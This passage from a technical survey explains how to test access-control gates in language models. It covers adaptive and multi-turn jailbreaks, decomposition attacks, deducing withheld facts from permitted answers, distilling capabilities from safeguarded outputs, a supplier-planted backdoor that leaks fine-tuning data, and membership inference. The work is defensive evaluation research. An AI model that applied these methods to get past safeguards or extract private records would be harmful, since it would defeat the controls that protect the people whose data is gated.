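| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.2% | 33% | 14.3% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |

Phi-4-reasoning with output training scored perfectly against the fixed prompts, but the adapted attacker still got through on 15% of requests. Adapted attacks didn't always do better, though. Three of the ACT models resisted almost all of them, and on the smallest Qwen model with output training, the fixed prompts worked better than the trained attacker. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and report whichever succeeds more often.

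The difference was much larger for hidden instructions. On one benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Qwen3-8B with output training, and adapted attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time. The adapted figure counts the best of eight attempts, but that explains little of the increase, since eight independent attempts at 2.5% each would succeed only 18% of the time. On GPT-OSS-20B, output training did better against the fixed attacks on this benchmark, but activation training did better against the adapted ones. A company choosing between them on the fixed test would therefore have picked the method that was weaker against adapted attacks.

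People are still useful as attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and at least one participant succeeded in every one. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The comparison favours people slightly, since hundreds of them worked in parallel and the search had a single run. But many employees could also attack a company's gate.

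### Circuit breaking and steering

Several gates work directly on the hidden activations. Circuit breaking trains a model so that forbidden requests lead its activations away from the states that produce an answer. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), a study of how well evaluators can bring out skills that a model hides, Hofstätter and colleagues combined circuit breaking with password-locking, aiming to make the locked skills harder to bring out than those of an ordinary password-locked model.

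He et al. rate this as the only earlier lock that withstands adversarial prompts, which seems too generous. Hofstätter et al. found that prompting could still bring out the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, although only fine-tuning worked on a code-writing task. Circuit Breakers also failed completely against an attacker adapted to it, which is another reason for doubt, although that test used harmful requests and no password.

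He and colleagues rebuilt the combination on DeepSeek-7B-Math but did not report any attacks on it. They tested how well it locked features against plain requests. Locking maths brought the maths score to zero, but it also cut the general knowledge score from 0.53 to 0.38. When they locked SQL as well, the maths score rose back to 0.38, almost its original 0.40. Training the second lock had practically removed the first, so a tester must repeat the whole test after every addition to a gate of this kind.

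Other gates leave the model's weights unchanged and instead use steering, which changes the activations while the model is answering. The server supplies the user's permission, so a false claim in the prompt doesn't change which steering applies. PERMIT, a system by Sun and colleagues, controls what a model may repeat from records in its prompt. It relies on the researchers' finding that changing only the permission in the prompt shifts the activations mostly along a few directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17 of 4,096 directions accounted for 80% of the variation.

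PERMIT learns a small set of such directions, which form the rows of a table *R*. For an activation *h*, the product *Rh* is a short list of numbers that describes how *h* lies along them. The more successful of its two versions replaces *h* with

$$h + \alpha R^{\top}\big(W_k R h + b_k - R h\big)$$

where *W<sub>k</sub>* and *b<sub>k</sub>* are learned separately for each permission level *k*, and α sets the strength. The part in brackets is the difference between the new short list and the old one, and *R*<sup>⊤</sup> turns it back into a change to the full activation. Everything outside the learned directions stays as it was. Strength matters, because a weak setting leaves leaks and a strong one also suppresses what the user may see. Sun and colleagues got the best balance at about 0.5.

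The tests used medical and administrative records, with attack prompts that claimed administrator rights or told the model to ignore the rules. The table shows the share of Llama 3.1 8B's replies that disclosed information the user was not permitted to see.

| Method | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 7.8% |
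| PERMIT, version above | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| PERMIT, weaker version | 0.1% | 2.2% |

PERMIT answered permitted questions about as accurately under attack as before. Sun and colleagues report attack results only for Llama, and they don't claim security against attackers who adapt. Qwen 2.5 7B would have been the harder test, because PERMIT leaked in 2.5% of that model's replies even without an attack. The protected records were also in the prompt, and a gate that keeps a model from repeating a document may be worse at protecting facts in the model's weights.

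The activation-anchored method of Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, needs no training. For each department in a company, it averages the activations at the end of some example questions and uses the average as an anchor. When a user asks something, the system measures how far the question's activations are from the anchor of the user's own department. Close questions go through unchanged and very distant ones get a refusal. For those in between, the system adds a steering vector:

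$$v = \alpha\,(c_p - h) - \beta \sum_{j} (c_j - h)$$

Here *c<sub>p</sub>* is the anchor of the user's department, and the sum covers the departments the user has no access to. The first term moves the activation towards the permitted anchor, and the second moves it away from the others. Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 for α and 0.02 for β. In one dimension, if *h* is 2, the user's anchor is at 0 and a forbidden one is at 5, then *v* = 0.6 × (−2) − 0.02 × 3 = −1.26, and the activation moves from 2 to 0.74. Zhang and colleagues set the lower threshold so that 95% of permitted questions fall below it, so about one permitted question in 20 is steered or refused.

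In the paper's test, attackers pretended to have another role or disguised their instructions. The attacks succeeded 8% to 10% of the time on three models, compared with 28% to 31% when the rules were only in the prompt. With no permission rules at all, the rate was about 90%, which shows little because there was nothing to get past. The test used made-up data, and each attack was a single message. At the invented company, a 9% success rate would release 36 of the 400 facts, far too many for staff records.

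Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who has unlimited queries, adapts, and manipulates individual tokens, but they describe no attack that searches for prompts this way. Such a search would be the most informative test of a steering gate. Shah and colleagues found that one direction in the activations accounted for much of what ACT had taught Qwen3-8B. Subtracting it strongly enough made the model comply with most jailbreaks again, and adding it to a model without ACT training made that model refuse almost all of them. Someone with the weights can subtract the direction directly, just as they can often unlock a password-locked model by fine-tuning. An outsider would have to use an automated search to look for a prompt with the same effect.

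### Running these tests on a gate

The invented company can begin with hand-written framings from several people, because these take little effort to write and show what curious staff would try. It can then test many-shot prompts, increasing the number of examples from a few to as many as fit in the model's context window. The examples should be about invented employees, since an attacker wouldn't have real records to use.

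The searches should run on the company's own copy of the model. GCG usually evaluates 256,000 candidate strings per fact, which would come to 102 million for 400 facts. It would be better to search for one string that works on 20 facts at once, which takes about 5 million evaluations at the same rate per fact, and then test it on the other 380. A string that also works on those facts is a more serious finding than one that works on a single fact, because one employee could share it with the others.

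When a search uses a model to write the prompts, the company should use the strongest model it can get and describe the gate to it in full, including the wording of the refusals. The search also needs a score, which is easy to get wrong when testing private facts. He et al. gave TAP the correct answers as its target, which is harmless for a maths skill if the test only checks whether the model refuses. In a test of staff facts, the attacking model could write Maria Okafor's salary into the prompt and get the chatbot to repeat it, and the test would wrongly count this as a leak.

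Nasr and colleagues saw a similar problem. One of their attacking models learned to score well by repeating the target phrase many times in the prompt, because language models tend to copy repeated text. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. The company can also catch this problem by sending every successful prompt to the floor model, which never learned the staff facts. If the floor model also gives the right salary, the answer was in the prompt or easy to guess.

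The results should state, next to each leak rate, how many candidates the search tried, which model wrote them, and what information about the gate that model was given. For the invented company, "no leaks" could mean none from 8,000 GCG candidates per fact or none from 256,000, which are different findings.

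## Testing many questions whose answers add up

An attacker can extract a gated fact over several messages. An employee at the invented company could lead the chatbot towards a salary over ten messages, or ask only questions the gate allows and work out the salary from the answers. When a gate covers a whole subject, an attacker can also collect thousands of permitted answers and train another model on them. A judge that reads one reply at a time will miss most of these attacks.

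### Escalation within one conversation

In a gradual escalation, each message asks for slightly more than the last. The employee might ask how the company's pay bands work, then which band senior analysts are in, then what people near the top of that band earn, and only then about Maria Okafor. A model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, including its own answers, so by the fourth message a direct answer is a natural continuation. Developers mostly train refusals on short, single exchanges, and SudoLM's training examples also consist of one question and one reply.

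*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) made this weakness widely known. Li and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and gave them an ordinary chat window. Each person had up to 30 minutes per harmful request, and up to three people could try the same request without seeing each other's work. The targets were four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different defence against jailbreaks. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-message attacks and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked.

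| Defence | Six automated attacks, one message | People, any number of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA, which trains refusals later in the reply too | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET, a commercial model with circuit breakers | 0% (the developers' own tests) | 70.4% |

The second row matters most for gates, because Locket's adapters also rely on latent adversarial training. In tests by He et al., attacks on Locket succeeded at most 5% of the time, but every attack put the whole request into one prompt. The two training procedures differ in detail, so Locket might do better than the model in the table, but nobody has checked.

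The comparison changes both the attacker, from programs to people, and the format, from single messages to conversations. About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one message, but the red-teamers had no reason to try to finish in one. Li and colleagues warn against treating the rates as a direct comparison between people and programs. The number of messages probably matters on its own, because *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) also got past circuit breakers with Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates step by step.

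Li and colleagues also attacked a model that had unlearned hazardous biology through RMU, the method that Skow and colleagues later tested in other languages. Red-teamers could work on the 43 open questions for as long as they liked, up to 240 hours in total. They recovered answers to 11 more questions than all six automated attacks combined, a difference of 25.6 percentage points. They had no training in biosecurity, and their successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average. According to one red-teamer, the model resisted fictional framings well but was weaker against attacks that built up over several messages. A test that used only fictional framings would therefore have made it look safer than it was.

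### Single-message and multi-message rates side by side

More messages do not always help the attacker. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues tested the same requests as single prompts and over several turns. On average, 21.0% worked as a single prompt and 24.1% over several turns, but the two forms differed much more in which requests got through. With Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single prompt. With GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several turns also worked as a single prompt, and a third of the successes worked only as a single prompt.

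*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report by the security vendor Cisco, is a larger comparison. It tested 15 commercial models, using 2,006 single prompts and several hundred multi-turn attacks on each. The table shows four of the models. The single-prompt figure for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite is from the news site DIGIT's account of the study.

| Model | Single prompts | Several turns |
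|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

All three Nova models did better over several turns. The two tests used different attacks, so the difference for any one model isn't due only to conversation length. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate by about 45 points, so a result holds only for the configuration tested.

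The multi-turn success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attack or per conversation. Conley and Chang measure it per attack, and their conversations contained about 4.8 attacks each. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 11% of attacks succeeded. The share of conversations with a success would be about 54% if no two successes fell in the same conversation, and 11% if every attack succeeded in some conversations and none did in the rest.

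A multi-turn attack usually sends more messages than a single-prompt attack, which gives it an advantage unrelated to escalation. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, gave every attack a budget of twelve calls to the target model per question. With this budget, Crescendo beat the best of three single-prompt jailbreaks on only one of seven models. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five multi-turn attacks and found that fixing the number of turns, retries and sampled strategies substantially changed which attack performed best, as did changing the judge.

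I could find no keyed gate in the literature that anyone has tested this way.

None of the tests of SudoLM, IdentityLock, Locket, sudoLLM and PERMIT includes an escalating conversation, and Almheiri and colleagues lied to their role-based models only in single messages. The closest test is an extension of the password test by Sam and colleagues, in which the user has to supply several passwords in the right order over several turns. It checks whether a model can keep track of a longer rule, but nobody tries to persuade the model to break it, and the rule is in the prompt rather than the weights. The best available evidence on whether a trained gate withstands escalation is therefore indirect. Refusals that hold against single messages often fail in conversation, and one unlearned model failed in the same way.

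### Working out a fact from permitted answers

Suppose the invented company lets everyone ask for the average salary in a department. Before Maria Okafor joins, the nine people in her department earn 52,000 euros on average. Afterwards there are ten, and the average is 52,940. With *n* people before, an average of *A* before and *A′* after, the newcomer's salary is

$$(n+1)A' - nA = 10 \times 52{,}940 - 9 \times 52{,}000 = 61{,}400$$

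The chatbot's two permitted answers let the employee calculate an exact salary that the gate was meant to withhold. The calculation assumes that nobody else's pay changed in between. If the other nine had received a 2% rise, the result would be 9,360 euros too high.

Requiring each average to cover at least five people doesn't protect Maria's salary, since these averages cover nine and ten. Rounding them to the nearest 100 euros still reveals her salary to within 950 euros. Rounding to the nearest 1,000 increases the possible error to 9,500 euros, which protects her fairly well but makes the averages less useful to a manager planning a budget.

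Some gated facts are easier than others to work out from permitted answers. A salary contributes to averages and totals, and a list of who approves whose holidays often reveals someone's line manager, but a home town affects few other answers. For each kind of gated fact, a tester should check which permitted answers depend on it.

Subjects such as virology are much more exposed, because an expert question usually breaks down into ordinary ones. In a decomposition attack, a weak model with no safeguards splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts, sends them to a stronger model, and combines the answers. Brown and colleagues tested this on 50 multiple-choice biosecurity questions, chosen because safety-trained models refuse them and weak models get them wrong. The table shows the share answered correctly, with twelve calls for each attack.

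| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of three single-prompt jailbreaks | Crescendo | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had the largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which refused almost everything when asked directly but answered 48.3% of the partial questions. Brown and colleagues found that splitting questions a strong model would answer anyway lowered accuracy, so the gain came from avoiding refusals. The weak model was close to guessing on its own, so some of the correct answers in the table are lucky guesses.

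Removing the gated facts from a model, instead of teaching it to refuse, does not necessarily stop this attack. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in their position paper on capability control that a model can work out harmful information again from harmless data. A person can do this too, for example by calculating a withheld figure from two averages.

### Measuring and limiting what the answers imply

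Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, give the formal account. They distinguish a security adversary, who wants the model to produce a forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who wants to learn something and doesn't care what form the answers take. A jailbreaker either gets the forbidden output or doesn't. For an inferential adversary, they measure how far the answers moved the adversary's belief towards the truth:

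$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *p*<sub>before</sub> is the probability that the adversary gives the correct answer before the conversation, and *p*<sub>after</sub> is the probability afterwards. If the adversary starts with an even guess among four options and ends 90% sure of the right one, the leakage is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. The formula multiplies the logarithm by *p*<sub>after</sub> so that small probabilities count for little. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but the formula gives 0.02 for the first and 1.98 for the second.

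The test used questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, with a filter checking everything that went into and came out of the target model. Each attack used about six exchanges. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, decomposition leaked 0.95 on average in biology, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, a jailbreak in which a model keeps rewriting one prompt. The filter raised 0.34 flags per decomposition attack and 1.15 per PAIR attack. Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, though the difference in one of the chemistry comparisons could easily be chance.

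The defence that Glukhov and colleagues propose is a limit, ε, on the expected leakage from any one answer, whatever the adversary asked and already believed. They then prove what follows for *k* questions asked in separate conversations:

$$\text{total leakage} \le k\varepsilon + \text{a term for answers that depend on one another}$$

The last term is zero if the answers are independent of each other once the gated fact is fixed. In the salary example, it accounts for nearly all of the leak. The average before Maria joined reveals nothing about her pay, and the average afterwards reveals little because it also depends on the other nine salaries. Together, the two averages give her exact salary. Limiting what each answer reveals therefore doesn't protect a fact that can be worked out only by combining answers.

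To keep each answer below ε, they suggest randomised response, which statisticians developed for surveys on embarrassing subjects. The system returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and an empty one otherwise, where

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{largest expected leakage from one answer}},\ 1\right)$$

Honest users get fewer useful answers in the same proportion, since an empty answer is no use to them. Suppose the worst single answer would leak 1.39, the gain from going from an even guess among four options to certainty. If the company wants to keep the total leak below 0.14 over 20 questions, ε is 0.007 and *t* is about 0.005. Honest users would then get a real answer to about one question in 200, even in the favourable case where the answers don't depend on one another. An attacker who repeats a question also uses up one of the 20.

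A second result covers every mechanism that keeps to the limit, not only randomised response. Roughly, honest users can still learn a lot only if what they want to know is largely unrelated to the gated fact, or if the answers push an attacker towards harmless conclusions. At the invented company, answers about the holiday policy could stay as useful as before, while answers to a manager's questions about the pay budget would become less useful. Nobody can calculate the worst case over all possible questions and beliefs for a real chatbot, and the paper's experiments cover only the attack. The result is less useful as a design than as a warning that a guarantee can limit what honest users learn.

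Differential privacy is a better-developed tool for averages. It adds a controlled amount of random noise to answers, so that no one person's data changes them much. Glukhov and colleagues draw a parallel with data privacy, where removing names from a dataset failed to protect people because someone could combine the remaining details with outside information.

### Training another model on permitted answers

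An attacker who collects enough permitted answers can stop asking questions altogether. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested this with eight hazardous chemistry tasks that commercial models refuse. The attack has three steps:

1. Write several thousand harmless questions from a neighbouring area of the same science.
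2. Collect the answers of a strong model with its safeguards in place.
3. Fine-tune an open model, whose refusals someone has already removed, on the questions and answers.

To ensure that any gain came from harmless material, the researchers filtered out everything that a model rated as potentially useful for weapons, which a real attacker would have no reason to do. They measured success as the share of the gap recovered, which has the same form as the recovered share. The floor is the open model before fine-tuning, and the ceiling is the strong model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its refusals bypassed. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

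| What the open model trained on | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmless answers | 38.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus's harmless answers | 71.1% |
| Harmless answers from a system guarded by classifiers | 49.0% |
| Answers about biology | 16.9% |
| Answers in the closest harmless area, from a smaller set of topics | 33.7% |
| Harmful answers, for comparison | 50.9% |

Training on textbooks, or on the open model's own answers, gave little or no improvement, so the gain depended on the strong model. The guarded system at first refused 99.92% of the harmless questions. The researchers then asked it about everyday subjects that draw on the same knowledge, and its answers were as useful as those from an unguarded model.

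The 71.1% still uses the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the ceiling. If Claude 4 Opus is better at these tasks, the attack recovered less than 71.1% of what Claude 4 Opus could do.

The scoring method also affects the result. A common method, counting technical keywords, put the gap recovered by Llama 3.3 70B at 61.5% instead of 38.8%. When the researchers planted mistakes in good answers, the keyword score detected 10.5% of them. Their method, in which a strong model compares each stage of an answer with reference answers, detected 50.9% and agreed with human experts on 88% of pairs.

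This attack can't recover the invented company's staff facts, such as Maria's home town, because the permitted answers don't contain them and training on those answers can't supply them. It threatens gates around a subject, where the permitted answers teach skills that carry over. Narrowing what the public may ask reduces the transfer, as the drop from 33.7% to 16.9% for biology suggests, but it also takes harmless knowledge away from honest users. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest vetting users before giving them advanced scientific help, which would add a second, wider gate.

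### Who counts as one attacker

Since the harm comes from combining answers, the tester has to decide whose answers to combine. Two employees could each ask for one of the two averages and then share the answers, and neither account would contain anything suspicious.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, worked out how much protection is possible when a service can't tell which accounts belong together. They imagine an ideal monitor that recognises exactly what each request would provide, and they let honest users ask for the same things as attackers do. If the monitor can't tell the two apart and the attacker tries each request once, the lowest attack success rate it can reach is

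$$\text{ASR} = \max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\}$$

where *B* is the number of honest requests that the service is willing to block and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In one of their set-ups, 91 tasks needed 365 separate pieces of help, and one honest user wanted each piece. Blocking one piece per task stops everything, at the cost of 91 honest requests out of 365, or 25%. If the service accepts blocking only 1% of them, or 3.65 requests, attacks succeed 96% of the time.

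Sun, Zhao and colleagues then tested ten policies: a baseline that blocked nothing, eight defences that a service could run, and one policy that had an exact list of what each request would provide. With limits of 1% on blocking these honest requests and 0.5% on blocking unrelated ones, every policy either broke the limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that the defences had not seen before, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

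A company is better placed than a public service to catch this, because employees can't create new logins at will. The invented company can therefore add up everything one person has asked, though it can't see which employees talk to each other. Sun, Zhao and colleagues also show that a monitor can work when honest users return under stable, recognisable accounts and attackers have to use new ones, at least if the attackers can't keep retrying.

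Judging each account's prompts together helps against a single attacker. Brown and colleagues kept each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30, and had a model judge them as a group. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC for detecting users running decomposition attacks rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could still hide by mixing in many harmless questions, which raised the rate of false alarms. A test of such a monitor should therefore include accounts that do this.

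### Running the test with a fixed budget

The tester first decides how many messages an attacker may send, because a large enough budget can produce almost any figure. At the invented company, 200 messages per test account, say 20 conversations of ten messages, is a plausible limit for someone trying to learn a particular salary. Real employees will usually care about one or two colleagues, so each account should use its messages on a few facts rather than all 400. As a control, single-prompt attacks on the same facts should also get 200 messages. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses a similar control, allowing five turns per conversation and adjusting the single-prompt attacks to make a comparable number of calls.

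Conversations shouldn't be too short. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), models' safety scores stayed stable for three or four turns and then fell sharply, so a three-turn test would have missed the fall. The tester should also record the message at which each leak occurred, because a leak on the first message is a failure against single prompts. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), the best framing in a multi-turn attack succeeded on the first message 72% of the time. Running one outline several times is a reasonable alternative to inventing many, because Zhang, Wei and colleagues found that repeated sampling from one fixed strategy could rival more elaborate methods.

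The next decision is whether to score replies, conversations or accounts. Suppose five test accounts hold ten conversations each, with ten replies per conversation, and each account gets one salary from one reply. The leak rate is 1% of replies, 10% of conversations and 100% of accounts. The account rate is what matters to the five people whose salaries leaked. Longer conversations also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it will flag almost 10% of harmless ten-reply conversations, so someone should check every flagged conversation against the true answers.

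Scoring replies, even over a whole account, misses a salary that can be worked out from several replies but appears in none of them. To catch this, the tester needs a solver, a strong model that can't query the chatbot. The solver receives everything that one account collected, along with what any employee knows, such as who joined which department and when, and has to state each target fact. The tester should decide beforehand how close a salary must be to count as correct, for example within 500 euros.

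The solver's score needs a floor and a ceiling. For the floor, the solver works from the same background and from answers to the same questions by a model that never learned the staff facts. If it can already calculate Maria's salary from averages in the annual report, the leak comes from the report. For the ceiling, it works from answers given to someone with the key. Suppose that out of 100 salaries it gets 4 right at the floor, 95 at the ceiling and 22 from the attacker's transcripts. The recovered share is (22 − 4)/(95 − 4), or about 20%, even though a judge reading the replies might have found no leak. The tester should then pool the transcripts of two or three accounts and run the solver again to see what colleagues could learn together.

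For a gate around a subject, the solver can also be a model trained on the permitted answers. The tester fine-tunes an open model on a fixed number of these answers and compares it with the same model trained on an equal amount of public text. In the study by Kaunismaa and colleagues, performance on some tasks stopped improving after 500 examples and on others was still improving at 10,000, so the tester should repeat the comparison at several training-set sizes.

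*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, recommends that a multi-turn test report the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker can see hidden signals from the safeguards, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether one harmful reply counts as a success or the attacker has to complete a whole task. A test of a gate should also report how many accounts' answers the solver combined. Safeguards can also behave differently in different products. CYGNET's chat window ends a conversation when its circuit breaker fires, but its API let Li and colleagues continue, which raised their success rate from 70.4% to 77.5%.

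## Testing whether training text can be drawn out

An employee may be able to get a gated fact without asking for it. If the invented company fine-tuned its chatbot on staff records, they could type the beginning of a record and let the model write the rest. A chatbot that refuses every question about Maria Okafor might still complete the line that ends with her salary.

### Why a model may complete what it would not answer

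Fine-tuning on a document raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If a record reads "Okafor, Maria, analyst, Porto, 61,400", the model learns to expect 61,400 after the preceding words, even if no training example asks what she earns. It learns to refuse from separate examples, in which a user asks a question and the assistant declines. Those examples don't cover prompts that contain only the first part of a record.

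The chat format makes it harder to extract training text. According to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), a chat model receives the user's text inside a marked turn, so it replies to a fragment instead of continuing it, and its safety training may also make it decline. ChatGPT produced training text despite both obstacles.

Newer chat models have the same weakness. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting thousands of nearly verbatim words of the first Harry Potter novel from each of four commercial models. The longest unbroken passage was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 821 for GPT-4.1. But a famous novel probably appears many times in the training data, while a staff record may appear only once. Even with *A Game of Thrones*, Grok 3 produced only 1.3% of the text, about 3,700 words.

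Models can also reproduce text from later training stages, which is where a gate's examples would be. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gave models only the opening markers of their chat format and sampled repeatedly. Many of the outputs were copies or near copies of examples from the models' later training. The study counted near copies by comparing embeddings. That method would be too loose for staff facts, because two records that differ only in the salary have almost identical embeddings.

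### Memorisation and canaries

A model has memorised a text if it gives the text a much higher probability than it would have without training on it. Extraction also requires the model to output the text.

To measure memorisation, a tester can plant canaries, which are made-up random phrases, in the training data and look for them afterwards. Suppose the company adds a record for an invented employee, Tomas Reiter, with the badge code 739104. After training, the tester gives the model the record up to the code and computes the probability of each of the million possible six-digit codes. If the real code comes eighth, its score is

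$$s = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of candidates}}{\text{rank}} = \log_2 \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{8} \approx 17$$

Each extra point halves the share of similar phrases that rank as high. A model that never saw the record would rank the code at random, so the score would be below 1 about half the time and would reach 17 by luck about eight times in a million. An attacker who could read the probabilities would need at most eight attempts to open Reiter's door, even if the model never wrote the code.

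### Fine-tuning questions recovered by the supplier of the base model

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, studied an attacker that gate tests rarely consider: the organisation that released the base model. (They are not the group behind the activation-anchor gate.) In their scenario, a company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data and puts it online, after which the organisation can only send prompts and read replies.

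Before releasing the model, the supplier trains in a backdoor, so that a secret instruction makes the model repeat user questions from its training data. After the company fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat questions from the company's data too. This works because common fine-tuning software computes the loss on the whole conversation, including the user's side, so the model learns to predict the questions even though it is only meant to write the answers.

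Zhang and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of 5,000 examples. In practical settings, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word. It recovered 94.9% when the attacker knew the first word of every question and how many questions began with each word. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it recovered 39.6% of the questions with the backdoor and 9.1% without it. Some of the 9.1% may be short, common questions that any model would produce.

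The attack needs many replies. In the practical setting, the attacker drew 2,000 replies for each likely first word, or up to 100,000 for 50 words, and many of them were wrong. A company that keeps logs should notice that volume.

The table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the attack. Overlap measures how much of a reply, on average, matches a real question word for word from its beginning.

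| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask the model for its training questions and see whether it is suspiciously good at this | Gave signs of a backdoor with an ordinary instruction as its trigger, but missed one with a nonsense trigger |
| Fine-tune for longer | Overlap rose from 10.5% after one pass through the data to 62.9% after ten |
| Add 1,000 examples of refusing jailbreaks | Overlap fell from 43.3% to 39.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 29.8% to 33.9% on Qwen 2.5 7B |
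| Add noise during training (differential privacy) | Overlap fell from 50.9% to about 1%, but accuracy on maths problems fell from 14.0% to 4.6% or less |
| Leave the questions out of the loss | Overlap fell from 29.8% to 5.2% |

The refusal examples cut the success rate of ordinary harmful requests on Llama from 74% to 29%, as intended, but hardly affected extraction. An attacker who discarded the refusals and sampled more replies got the overlap back to 44.9%. This is only indirect evidence about gates, because a gate's refusal examples would be about gated questions instead of harmful ones, but it suggests that learning to refuse one kind of request doesn't prevent extraction.

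Zhang and colleagues conclude that no defence worked well enough, although leaving the questions out of the loss made extraction infeasible. They present that result as showing what the attack depends on. Leaving the questions out has little downside, and SudoLM's loss already scores only the replies. However, this protects only the questions, because a model can't learn the gated answers unless they count towards the loss. Zhang and colleagues did not try to recover answers. At the invented company, the questions alone would reveal who is on the staff list and what the records cover, but not the salaries.

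### Checking whether a text was in the training data

Attackers can also use membership inference, the technique behind the DDI, to check whether a text they already have was in the training data. A positive result can itself reveal private information. If a clinic fine-tuned a model on its patients' messages, confirming that a message was in the training data confirms that its writer was a patient.

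The simplest attack assumes that a text was in the training data if the model gives it a high probability. This often fails because some texts are easier to predict than others, whether or not the model has seen them. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) look instead at how much the model could still improve on a text. When they briefly trained a model further on 1,000 texts it had seen and 1,000 it had not, the average loss fell by 0.125 on the seen texts and 0.368 on the new ones.

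An outsider can't train the model further, so their method, ICP-MIA, imitates the extra training with a hint in the prompt. The hint *C* might be the same question with a reworded answer, or with about half the answer's words blanked out. For a question *x* and answer *y*, the score is

$$\text{score} = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid C, x)$$

Suppose the hint raises the log-probability of one answer from −30 to −28, for a score of −2, and that of another from −45 to −20, for a score of −25. The hint added little for the first answer, so the model was probably trained on that answer. The attack tries several hints and keeps the lowest score.

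The table compares the two attacks on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The last two columns show the share of training texts that each attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of the other texts.

| Fine-tuning data | AUC, probability alone | AUC, ICP-MIA | Identified, probability alone | Identified, ICP-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' questions | 0.770 | 0.942 | 4.2% | 17.2% |
| Medical instructions | 0.907 | 0.959 | 26.6% | 32.6% |
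| News summaries | 0.929 | 0.965 | 8.8% | 51.8% |

An attack with an AUC of 0.942 would be less useful for finding salaries than that figure suggests. If an attacker wrote out 25 possible salaries for each of 100 employees, 100 of the 2,500 records would be true. At the rates for patients' questions, the attack would pick out about 17 true records and 24 false ones. The attacker would probably do worse in practice, because the false records would differ from the true ones by only one number. Taking the highest-scoring salary for each employee would work better, and would turn membership inference into a guess among 25 candidates.

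These results come from training all the weights. With LoRA adapters, the AUC of ICP-MIA was at most 0.83, and it identified fewer than 10% of the training texts at the same error rate. With noise added during training, every attack did about as well as guessing, with an AUC below 0.54, although that test also used a smaller model. Hiding the token probabilities helped less. A version of ICP-MIA that estimates them from the wording of replies still had an AUC of 0.91 on patients' questions.

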